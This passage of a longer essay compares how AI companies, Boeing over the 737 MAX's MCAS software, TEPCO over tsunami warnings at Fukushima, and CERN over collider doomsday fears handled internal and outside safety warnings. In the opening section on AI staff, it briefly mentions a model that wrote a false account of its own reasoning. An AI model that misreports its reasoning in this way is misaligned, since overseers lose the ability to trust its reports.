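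Departures can make a workforce calmer without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried. Each year 30% of them leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and 15% of the replacements are very worried. After two years the company has about 186 very worried employees. An executive might think that staff had been reassured, when many of the worried employees had left.

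Leaving can also intensify the race. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and started a company that presented itself as more careful, and it became OpenAI's main competitor. In September, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced another option, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who stay to ask how they could use their leverage.

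### How common each view is

These reports don't show what share of staff agrees with Coxon. Mills's two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, said that "many" employees had lost faith in safe release, but "many" could mean 50 people or half the company. The New York Times spoke to a dozen people and the BBC to several. Because most of the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell whether some of them spoke to more than one reporter. If the three articles relied on largely the same people, they would provide much less evidence than they seem to.

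People who contact reporters are also unusual, because worried employees have a reason to take the risk and those who think everything is going reasonably well don't. Reporters look for a story, which could just as easily mislead readers about the sceptics. The BBC looked for people who doubted the warning and found some, which shows that they exist but not that they are numerous. Silence is hard to interpret too. According to Leahy, worried staff kept quiet before September to avoid looking extreme. Since then, sceptics whose colleagues are publicly frightened may have had a similar reason to say nothing.

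Anonymous sources are much better for learning what the worries are than how many people share them. If one person with access describes a model that wrote a false account of its reasoning, their number hardly matters, because the company can check its records to see whether the model did it.

A company that wanted to know how many of its employees were worried could easily estimate the number. It could pick 100 employees at random, let an outside group question them anonymously, and publish the results. If half said they doubted that the next model would be safe to release, the true share among all staff would probably be between 40% and 60%, provided nearly everyone answered. This would be a better measure of how common the view is than the accounts of two dozen people who chose to speak. A reporter can't run such a survey because only the company has the list of employees.

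## Boeing and the airline that asked for simulator training

In 2017 the Indonesian airline Lion Air considered giving its pilots simulator training before they flew Boeing's new 737 MAX. Bloomberg reported that the airline dropped the idea after Boeing convinced it the training was unnecessary. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. In both crashes, false sensor readings triggered flight-control software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual.

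Lion Air raised a safety question that it could not answer alone, because Boeing had the test results. It was not quite an outside critic, since it was a customer and had not called the aircraft unsafe.

### What Boeing staff wrote

Gates and Kamb report in *Boeing worker on Max* that in January 2020 Boeing gave Congress more than 100 pages of internal messages in which employees spoke of deceiving regulators and airlines. Boeing had redacted Lion Air's name, but a House committee restored it in excerpts it gave to reporters (Fortune, 2020).

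*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, identifies Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, as the main author of the messages. On 5 June 2017 he told a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator, "maybe because of their own stupidity", and that he was scrambling to fix this, adding "idiots". The colleague was astonished because a sister airline was "already flying it", according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). That was apparently Malindo Air of Malaysia, which had flown the first MAX passengers only the month before, so its few weeks of safe flights were almost no evidence about a rare fault.

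Forkner was more polite to the airlines themselves. That same week, he emailed one that was considering simulator sessions to say there was "absolutely no reason" for them. He said that once the engines were running, the only difference in procedure from the previous model, the 737 NG, was that the landing-gear handle had no "off" position. He did give the airline a reason, but it depended on Boeing's list of differences being complete, and the airline had no way of knowing what Boeing had removed from the list.

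In December he boasted to a colleague that he had made a foreign airline "feel stupid" for wanting extra training, and that he was saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete. It decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a 1967 design that sits low to the ground. The engines on the 737 NG already hung only 17 inches above the runway, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

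This changed how the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If pilots added thrust with the nose already high, the nose rose further and the aircraft could stall, meaning that its wings lost lift. In one test manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules call for smooth resistance. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these did not solve the problem, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked in three steps.

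1. It read the angle of attack from a sensor on the front of the aircraft. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the angle was too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the reading was still too high afterwards, it could do so again.

Lowering the nose lowers the reading of an accurate sensor, and MCAS stops. If the sensor reads far too high, the reading may stay above the limit however far the nose drops, so MCAS keeps pushing the nose down. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by 21 degrees.

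FAA officials in Seattle, who decided how much training pilots needed, saw little to worry about in the early version of MCAS, which Boeing described as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it much more power to move the tail. The Seattle officials learned of this only after the Lion Air crash. An international team of aviation authorities later concluded that, with full details, the FAA would probably have recognised that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator. The elevator is the part of the tail that pilots move by pulling back on the column, so a crew could pull as hard as possible and still fail to counter MCAS.

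### What Boeing did not pass on

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, its customers or their pilots about this. In 2015 Boeing engineers asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and in 2016 they asked whether a pilot could counteract MCAS if it activated repeatedly. One of those who raised concerns was an employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that colleagues had not investigated these concerns thoroughly, and that nobody passed them to the FAA because no rule specifically required it.

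In the minutes of a 2013 meeting, a Boeing employee gave one reason for playing MCAS down. If Boeing emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the more powerful version, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed to the request. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the two models.

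Boeing's lawyer wrote to the committee in September 2020 that the company had not hidden MCAS. The lawyer said that over many years employees had repeatedly mentioned it by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence from regulators, or even from some airlines. But someone could know that MCAS existed without knowing that one bad sensor could activate it repeatedly. The international team found that Boeing had delivered its information in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, which made the implications hard to see.

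Some people inside Boeing also lacked important facts about MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved it without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgements of motive, but it matters less for the emails, which Boeing employees wrote before either crash.

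Unpublished test results can justify discounting an outsider, but Boeing's results supported Lion Air's request for simulator training. In a 2012 test, Boeing's own pilot reacted too slowly, which was a reason to give other pilots more practice. An employee who knew about the test should have taken the request more seriously than Lion Air did.

### What simulator training would have cost Boeing

Boeing wanted the FAA to approve "Level B" training, which pilots can do on a computer, for anyone moving from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX. The FAA eventually estimated that the course took about two hours. Boeing was selling the MAX on this basis before it had permission. In July 2014, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed, it announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course.

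Under a December 2011 contract, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. Boeing would also have had to pay certain training costs beyond ten hours. By October 2019, Southwest had 34 grounded MAX aircraft, 246 on firm order and options on 115 more, so Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million.

Lion Air's use of simulators would not by itself have triggered that payment. But it would have weakened a selling point, and other airlines or regulators might have asked why Lion Air thought the training was necessary. In March 2017 Forkner wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training.

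He also had personal reasons to resist. In 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". A month after the FAA's provisional approval, his team won a company award for helping to develop the training. He may have sincerely believed that simulators were pointless, since people tend to interpret evidence in favour of their own side, as the lawsuit experiments showed.

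Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who managed the MAX programme, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was about safety rather than money. Leverkuhn said that a pilot might fly a 737 NG to Kansas City and a MAX onwards the same day, and should not have to keep remembering which one they were flying. That is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle alike, but it does not justify avoiding practice with a system that only the MAX has.

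Both men said they knew little about the Southwest contract. Teal also said he did not recall MCAS being a concern for Level B, but in May 2013 he had emailed senior staff a list of risks to the training goal. One risk on the list was a change caused by adding MCAS.

The FAA's Seattle officials also had doubts. In May 2015 they wrote that computer training would probably be insufficient and named six systems that might require more, at least one of which they thought would need a full flight simulator. Boeing eventually satisfied them about the six systems, which did not include MCAS. So people outside the company were right to suspect that the training was inadequate, but for reasons that had little to do with the crashes.

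### Whether the airline was to blame

Other organisations besides Boeing made mistakes before the Lion Air crash. Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, had refurbished the faulty sensor and approved it for use, and the test after its installation in Denpasar did not reveal the error. An alert could have warned the crew that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing employees knew that the alert did not work on most of the MAX fleet, but the company had not told the airlines.

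Boeing and the FAA also pointed to the pilots. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called the Lion Air crash a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* notes that the accident investigations examined how the crews performed. But Boeing's own test pilot had reacted too slowly in 2012, and FAA guidance asks manufacturers to consider whether crews can cope with a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill".

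Blaming the crews is also a poor defence of what Forkner told airlines. If Lion Air's pilots were weaker than Boeing's, the airline had more reason to train them, and it showed good judgement if it suspected this. In 2014, when Forkner proposed describing a way of trimming the aircraft as a "very intuitive basic pilot skill", a colleague made a similar point, replying that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots who relied on automation. "Probably true," Forkner answered, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

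In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner of criminal fraud charges over the MAX, but it did not have to decide whether he had given airlines good advice. He had not invented the policy he was defending, and the committee blamed his hard sell on an implied message from management.

### What a simulator could have taught

If Lion Air had insisted on simulator training, its pilots might have had to wait for it. Boeing's simulator supplier announced what it called the first full flight simulator for the MAX in November 2017, five months after Forkner's message. In February 2018, a Boeing employee counted 180 open discrepancy reports on the MAX simulator at London Gatwick.

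The training's content would have been a bigger problem. A course based on Boeing's list of differences would not have included MCAS, so pilots would have practised with the new displays and the landing-gear handle. The session Lion Air considered would probably not have saved its passengers, though it could have helped if an instructor had happened to rehearse a tail that moved by itself.

Practice with an MCAS failure is much more likely to have helped. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have experienced MCAS and its failures in a simulator and rehearsed the recovery. The second crash suggests that reading about MCAS was not enough, because the Ethiopian crew could not regain control even though Boeing had by then sent airlines a message about it. Three months after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving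 MCAS out of the training manuals remained valid.

In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The New York Times reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not been using the right emergency procedures. Boeing had also redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, which protects passengers even when a pilot reacts slowly.

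Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, goes further in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). He argues that if Boeing had told the FAA about the safety problems, the resulting training would have prevented both crashes. He represents one side, and nobody can be sure how a trained crew would have coped. But because Boeing withheld the information, the FAA and the airlines could not test this in a simulator.

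Lion Air had no apparent reason to suspect MCAS, so its question was vague, much like the unease OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. Boeing could have answered it properly by telling the airline what the software did and how it could fail.

### The criminal case

In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In January 2024, two days before that agreement expired, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors concluded in May that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

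Under a new deal in 2025, the government dropped its demand for a guilty plea. According to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and put $444.5 million into a fund for victims, or about $1.28 million for each person killed. Prosecutors argued that a jury might otherwise acquit the company. O'Connor had earlier said that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". He thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

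Thirty-one families appealed. One relative, Paul Njoroge, lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash and thought there could be no meaningful accountability without a trial (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families actively supported the deal and that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). The appeals court ruled against the families in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

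AVweb has since reported that payments from the victims' fund were about to begin. The charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, so even a trial might not have examined what Boeing's staff told Lion Air.

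## Japan's nuclear industry and the seismologists

Judging whether a nuclear power station will survive an earthquake takes both seismologists, who estimate how hard the ground may shake and how high the sea may rise, and nuclear engineers, who work out what that would do to a reactor. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down, and the accident displaced more than 160,000 people, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. A seismologist had warned of this kind of accident in 1997, and a prominent nuclear engineer had replied that he was a nobody in nuclear engineering.

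### The seismologist and the engineer

Katsuhiko Ishibashi of Kobe University had been right about earthquake risk before. In 1994 he published a book suggesting that Japan's building codes put its cities at risk, and his boss made him go to the Construction Ministry to apologise for it. Five months later an earthquake in Kobe killed more than 5,500 people. Bloomberg's *Vindicated Seismologist Says Japan Still Underestimates Threat to Reactors* (2011) reports that the nuclear regulator did not immediately re-evaluate its standards after Kobe. A Science Ministry pamphlet that year called the plants "safe from the ground up".

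In October 1997 Ishibashi published an article on *genpatsu-shinsai*, his term for an earthquake disaster and a nuclear accident that make each other worse. His example was the Hamaoka plant in Shizuoka prefecture. A large earthquake could cut off the plant's outside power and send a tsunami over its 6-metre defences. The water would flood the backup diesel generators, cooling would fail, and the fuel would melt.

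The prefecture asked industry experts about the article. Haruki Madarame, then an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, wrote to the Shizuoka legislature in 1997 that "in the field of nuclear engineering, Mr. Ishibashi is a nobody". The quotation comes from Jason Clenfield's Bloomberg article of November 2011, when Madarame headed Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission. He was not strictly an insider when he wrote the letter, since he worked for a university and not for Hamaoka's owner, Chubu Electric.

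Madarame's remark was probably true, but only the last steps of Ishibashi's argument were about nuclear engineering. Madarame could have challenged those steps, for example by showing that water could not reach the generators. The earlier steps, about the earthquake and the wave, were seismology, a field in which Madarame had no standing.

Chubu Electric gave a fuller answer on its website. According to Electricity Forum's *Chubu Electric Claims Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Quake-Resistant*, the company said the plant stood directly on bedrock and could tolerate a magnitude-8.5 earthquake, and that national inspections had confirmed this. This addressed the fear that the buildings would collapse, but not the risk of flooded generators. The inspections were also weak evidence against Ishibashi, who told the Los Angeles Times that the government's main criteria for judging plants safe were "absolutely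 wrong".

In October 2011 a reporter asked Madarame whether he had changed his mind. Madarame replied that Ishibashi had "contributed a lot to the revisions to the earthquake guidelines". Ishibashi (2015) recounts in a monograph of the Seismological Society of Japan that he joined the revision panel in 2001 but resigned during its final meeting in 2006 because he could not accept the result.

Ishibashi may have overreached too. Two months after the accident, he told parliament that shaking had quite possibly wrecked the reactors before the tsunami arrived (Ishibashi, 2011). He based this partly on the work of a former reactor engineer, and in a later paper he put the peak shaking in the ground beneath the plant at 675 Gal (gravity is about 980 Gal), above the 600 Gal that TEPCO had planned for. But of four major inquiries, only the parliamentary one, on which Ishibashi sat, stressed possible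 earthquake damage. The other three blamed the loss of backup power on the tsunami, according to Okamoto (2013), who sides with Ishibashi. The parliamentary inquiry said only that it could not rule out earthquake damage.

### Warnings about the sea

Other seismologists were worried about the coast where the accident happened. In July 2002 a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, forecast a 20% chance within 30 years of an earthquake as big as the one that caused a huge tsunami in 1896. It could strike anywhere near the Japan Trench, which runs along the north-east coast. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist central to the forecast, later said that government interference had kept anyone from acting on it (The Japan Times' *State ignored predictions 10 years before 3/11 tsunami, says seismologist*, 2016).

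The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded the plains north of Fukushima and left sand far inland. Yukinobu Okamura, who headed the national Active Fault and Earthquake Research Centre, cited the tsunami in June 2009 at a government review of Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO executive rebuffed him because the company and the government believed earthquakes were the greater threat, according to a newspaper report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

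Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011) quotes the same report as saying that none of the seven panel members assigned to study the plant was a tsunami expert. The group had met 22 times since April 2008. So even where seismologists were included, tsunami expertise was not treated as necessary.

A thousand-year tsunami has about a 4% chance of occurring during the 40 years that a reactor might run, which is large enough to plan for. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, called the accident preventable and found that, among other faults in their risk assessment, TEPCO and its regulator had paid too little attention to such tsunamis.

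### TEPCO's 15.7 metres

When Okamura spoke, TEPCO had known for about a year that the plant might flood. In 2008 its staff had used the 2002 forecast to model an earthquake off Fukushima like the one of 1896, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO was then designing for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, which it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. The four reactors that later suffered most stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. Waves as high as 14 metres hit the plant in 2011, according to TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*.

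Sakae Muto, a senior manager in TEPCO's nuclear division, heard about the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in June 2008. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assumptions behind it before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO did not tell the regulator about the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

TEPCO defended Muto's decision in its accident report of June 2012. It described the figure as a trial calculation from a hypothetical source, because experts had not agreed on a model for such an earthquake off Fukushima. That doubt was scientifically fair, because the 1896 earthquake had struck further north and the forecasters had assumed that a similar one could happen anywhere along the trench.

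The forecast can be used to estimate roughly what it cost to wait. For the whole trench, a 20% chance in 30 years means a yearly chance of

1 − 0.8^(1/30) ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74%

Suppose that a quarter of the trench threatened the plant, that a large earthquake there would have wrecked it, and that the study took four years. Then the chance of a disaster during the study was also about 0.74%. A court later ordered former TEPCO executives to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident. If that was the potential loss, the expected cost of waiting was about ¥96 billion, close to the ¥100 billion that Hamaoka's owner expected in 2011 to spend on a seawall.

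An executive who gave the forecast only a one-in-four chance of being right would still face an expected loss of about ¥24 billion. Watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would probably have cost far less. So even if Muto was right to doubt the estimate, he may have been wrong to leave the plant as it was while others checked it.

### Why new precautions were awkward

The government approved Fukushima Daiichi's first reactor in 1966, just before plate tectonics became the standard account of why earthquakes happen. A review panel wrote that earthquakes had never damaged the site, and nobody imagined that the plant faced a huge fault where one plate slides under another. Those early assurances could become outdated without anyone being careless. But a company that has told its neighbours a plant is safe cannot easily announce a higher seawall, because they will ask whether the plant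 was safe before and whether it should keep running until the wall is finished.

The parliamentary investigation of 2012 found evidence that the industry thought this way. According to Ishibashi's 2015 paper, the investigation found that the federation of power companies had interfered behind the scenes in the revision of the earthquake guidelines. The federation feared that a big change would threaten existing reactors and help the people suing to close them. It got some panel members to speak for it and worked to hold one of the shaking standards to about 450 Gal.

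The revised guidelines came out in September 2006. Ten months later an earthquake struck TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and TEPCO estimated the shaking in the bedrock under one reactor at 1,699 Gal. That number isn't directly comparable to the 450 Gal, which applied only to earthquakes on unidentified faults, but the gap gave little support to a low standard.

Ishibashi was both a member of the inquiry and an aggrieved member of the guideline panel, so his account is not neutral. But TEPCO admitted much the same about itself. In a reform plan of October 2012, which was more candid than the account it had published in June, TEPCO wrote that it had worried that extra measures against severe accidents would alarm local people, strengthen the anti-nuclear movement and complicate its lawsuits.

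The regulators had approved the plants, so they had their own assurances to protect. Ishibashi told parliament that when he criticised them in the Mainichi newspaper after the 2007 earthquake, the Nuclear Safety Commission asked the newspaper to correct or delete the article but never contacted him. He also said that researchers at state institutes who disagreed could only keep quiet. If so, official experts would have appeared to agree more than they did.

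In 2011 a spokesman for another nuclear operator, Japan Atomic Power, told Bloomberg, "We can't respond to every claim by every scientist." He added that the standards were based on the findings of government-appointed experts. The company had acknowledged a few years earlier that an active fault ran under one of its reactors. No company can answer every claim, but the spokesman assumed that the appointed experts were the right ones, which was the point in dispute.

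Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and made Shimazaki deputy head of the new one. He left in 2014 and complained publicly in 2016 that the new regulator was not doing enough about earthquake risks, according to Reuters' *Former Japan nuclear regulator lashes out over earthquake standards* (2016).

### How far anyone could have foreseen it

The seismologists did not predict the 2011 disaster. In his 2007 article *Why Worry?*, Ishibashi put the highest risk at Hamaoka and at the cluster of plants on Wakasa Bay, on the other side of the country from Fukushima. A government that trusted him completely might have strengthened those plants before Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's own estimate assumed a magnitude of 8.3, and the 2011 earthquake released about 11 times as much energy as one of that size.

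As of 1 January 2011, the government's published estimates also put the chance of severe shaking within 30 years at 0.0% at Fukushima Daiichi, compared with 84% at Hamaoka. The journalist Yoshiko Sakurai (2011) cited these figures to argue that nobody should base policy on such numbers. The estimates covered shaking and not tsunamis, so they did not contradict the 2002 forecast, but an executive who saw both could reasonably have wondered how much seismologists knew.

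Ishibashi accepts part of this. In his 2015 paper he wrote that seismologists cannot objectively determine the strongest possible shaking at a given plant. He called this a *trans-scientific* question, physicist Alvin Weinberg's term for questions that can be asked of science but not answered by it. He thought experts should give a range of possibilities and society should then decide how cautious to be. If he is right, neither seismologists nor nuclear engineers can settle the matter by authority.

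His 1997 warning was also useful even though he had the location wrong. Anyone who accepted that a tsunami could flood the backup generators at Hamaoka could have checked where the generators stood at every other plant on the coast.

### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone at TEPCO, but in 2015 a panel of ordinary citizens forced a trial. Muto, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, were charged with professional negligence over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients after the evacuation. The three argued that the data they had seen were unreliable, and Takekuro told the court that it was "difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure".

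The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in September 2019, in a verdict that depended on whether they could have predicted the tsunami. A higher court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of the other two.

TEPCO's shareholders, however, at first won a civil case. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives, including Katsumata, to pay the company the ¥13 trillion. The Tokyo High Court then considered much the same warnings. On 6 June 2025 it overturned the ruling because it thought the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

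Courts also disagreed about whether the state was liable. In March 2018 the Tokyo District Court held that the government and TEPCO could have prevented the accident with better precautions. But in June 2022 the Supreme Court cleared the government in other evacuees' cases, and lower courts have followed it. The Tokyo High Court, for example, ruled that a seawall based on the estimates of the time would not have kept the water out. That reasoning concerns prevention more than foresight, and it is most convincing if a wall was the only precaution available, but TEPCO could also have moved generators uphill.

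A criminal court decides whether particular people are guilty of a crime. It doesn't judge whether a precaution was worth its cost, so none of these rulings shows that TEPCO was right to wait.

TEPCO's many defeats in compensation cases do not show that it was careless either. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered it to pay about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees under a law that makes it liable whether or not it was negligent, and again found the state not responsible (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*). The Supreme Court had dismissed appeals in nine similar group lawsuits in January. On 16 October the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay in another Fukushima case, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees.

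## Physicists and the fear that a collider would destroy the Earth

Japan's nuclear industry disregarded seismologists whose main warning was sound. The people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would destroy the Earth, by contrast, were almost certainly wrong. Some physicists described them in much harsher terms than "uninformed", but two others spent nine months on the question and produced a better argument for the collider's safety than physicists had relied on before.

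The LHC is a 27-kilometre ring beneath the border between France and Switzerland. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, designed it to collide protons at energies of up to 7 trillion electronvolts each, more than any earlier machine. A collision releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes colliding, but in a space far smaller than an atom. Critics feared that this concentration of energy could create a tiny black hole that would settle inside the Earth and consume it. They also feared *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter, until the Earth was an inert ball about a hundred metres across.

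### Where the fears came from

The dispute began with an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. In 1999 Walter Wagner wrote to Scientific American to ask whether RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law article critical of CERN, reports that the press took up the idea. The laboratory then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. They ruled out both disasters and called a collider powerful enough to make dangerous black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

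Other physicists undermined that assurance within two years. In 2001 they calculated that if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make a black hole every second. The RHIC report had assumed the usual three dimensions of space, as almost anyone would have.

In 2003 a panel appointed by CERN gave a new safety argument, that a microscopic black hole should vanish almost instantly. The panel relied on Stephen Hawking's calculation in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass. But nobody had observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a leading expert on it, said in a paper he co-wrote that its existence was "an open question". Wagner cited the paper against CERN. Unruh answered that the critics had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

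Two of the later critics were scientists. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory at the University of Tübingen, calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth just over five years after the first full-energy collisions. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued only that CERN had not excluded every risk, and suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps.

Wagner and other critics asked a federal court in Hawaii for an injunction in Sancho v. US Department of Energy, but the court dismissed the case in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction. Rössler took part in another failed lawsuit. CERN is immune from legal process in its host countries, and Johnson found that no court had considered whether the collider was dangerous. The lawsuits therefore did not force CERN to defend its physics. It had already set up a new safety group in 2007, after questions from the press and the public.

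### What physicists said about the critics

In 2008 Brian Cox, a physicist at the University of Manchester, told the Radio Times that the doomsday stories came from "a small group of nutters", according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He added that these people also thought relativity was a Jewish conspiracy and the Moon landings were faked. His remarks did not address the arguments of Rössler or Plaga, which used relativity.

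John Ellis, a senior CERN theorist, called the critics "nuts" in a talk to colleagues and hinted that Wagner was suing for money. Johnson points out that Wagner wanted an injunction, not damages. CERN never formally answered Rössler. It arranged for a physicist at a German institute to comment on his argument. The physicist called the argument invalid, and CERN posted the comments on a website about its environmental record.

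The physicists had some excuse for losing their temper. Discover's *Letter to LHC scientists you are evil and dangerous* reported that one correspondent told them, "You are evil and dangerous", and Futurismic's *Death threats over Large Hadron Collider* (2008) reported that, according to Cox, Wilczek had received death threats. They also had a motive for playing down the risk. In 1993 the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Ellis told his colleagues that he worried more about humanity's threat to the LHC than about the LHC's threat to humanity.

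### The cosmic-ray argument

Ellis also helped write CERN's scientific answer, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). The review argued that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with far more energy than the LHC's protons.

A cosmic ray hits a proton that is almost at rest, so most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward. The energy available to make new particles is about

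√(2 × energy of the cosmic ray × rest energy of a proton)

A proton's rest energy is about 0.00094 TeV. A cosmic ray of 100,000 TeV hitting a stationary proton therefore has a collision energy of √(2 × 100,000 × 0.00094), or about 14 TeV, the same as two LHC protons colliding head-on.

About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so it has undergone roughly 3.5 × 10²² of these collisions. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors over their planned lifetimes. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface, about a billion.

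For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could also use measurements from RHIC. Strangelets would have to form in a fireball at more than a trillion degrees, which the physicists compared to making an ice cube in a furnace. The LHC would be at least as hot as RHIC and spread the necessary matter more thinly, so it should make fewer strangelets, if they exist at all. Ellis and colleagues added that the first thousand collisions of heavy nuclei at the LHC would be enough to initially test the model behind this argument.

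### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

The weak point of the cosmic-ray argument is the difference in speed between black holes made by cosmic rays and those that might be made at the LHC. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would carry the ray's momentum and travel at nearly the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it could pass straight through the Earth and hit only about one particle. At the LHC, two protons meet head-on and their momenta largely cancel, so a black hole could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth might therefore have survived billions of years of cosmic rays without ever trapping such a black hole.

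In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took this possibility seriously enough to ask what would happen if Hawking was wrong, though they thought it extremely unlikely. Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 papers on making black holes, and said he took up the safety question because that paper had caused so much concern. Mangano worked at CERN and belonged to its safety group.

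Giddings and Mangano first considered black holes with an electric charge, which most would have when they formed. Matter slows charged particles in a well-understood way, so the Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones. Since both bodies have lasted billions of years, charged black holes must be harmless. To be dangerous, a black hole would have to lose its charge but not evaporate, and nobody had a consistent theory in which that happens. Giddings and Mangano admitted that they could not strictly rule out this possibility, so they went on to neutral black holes.

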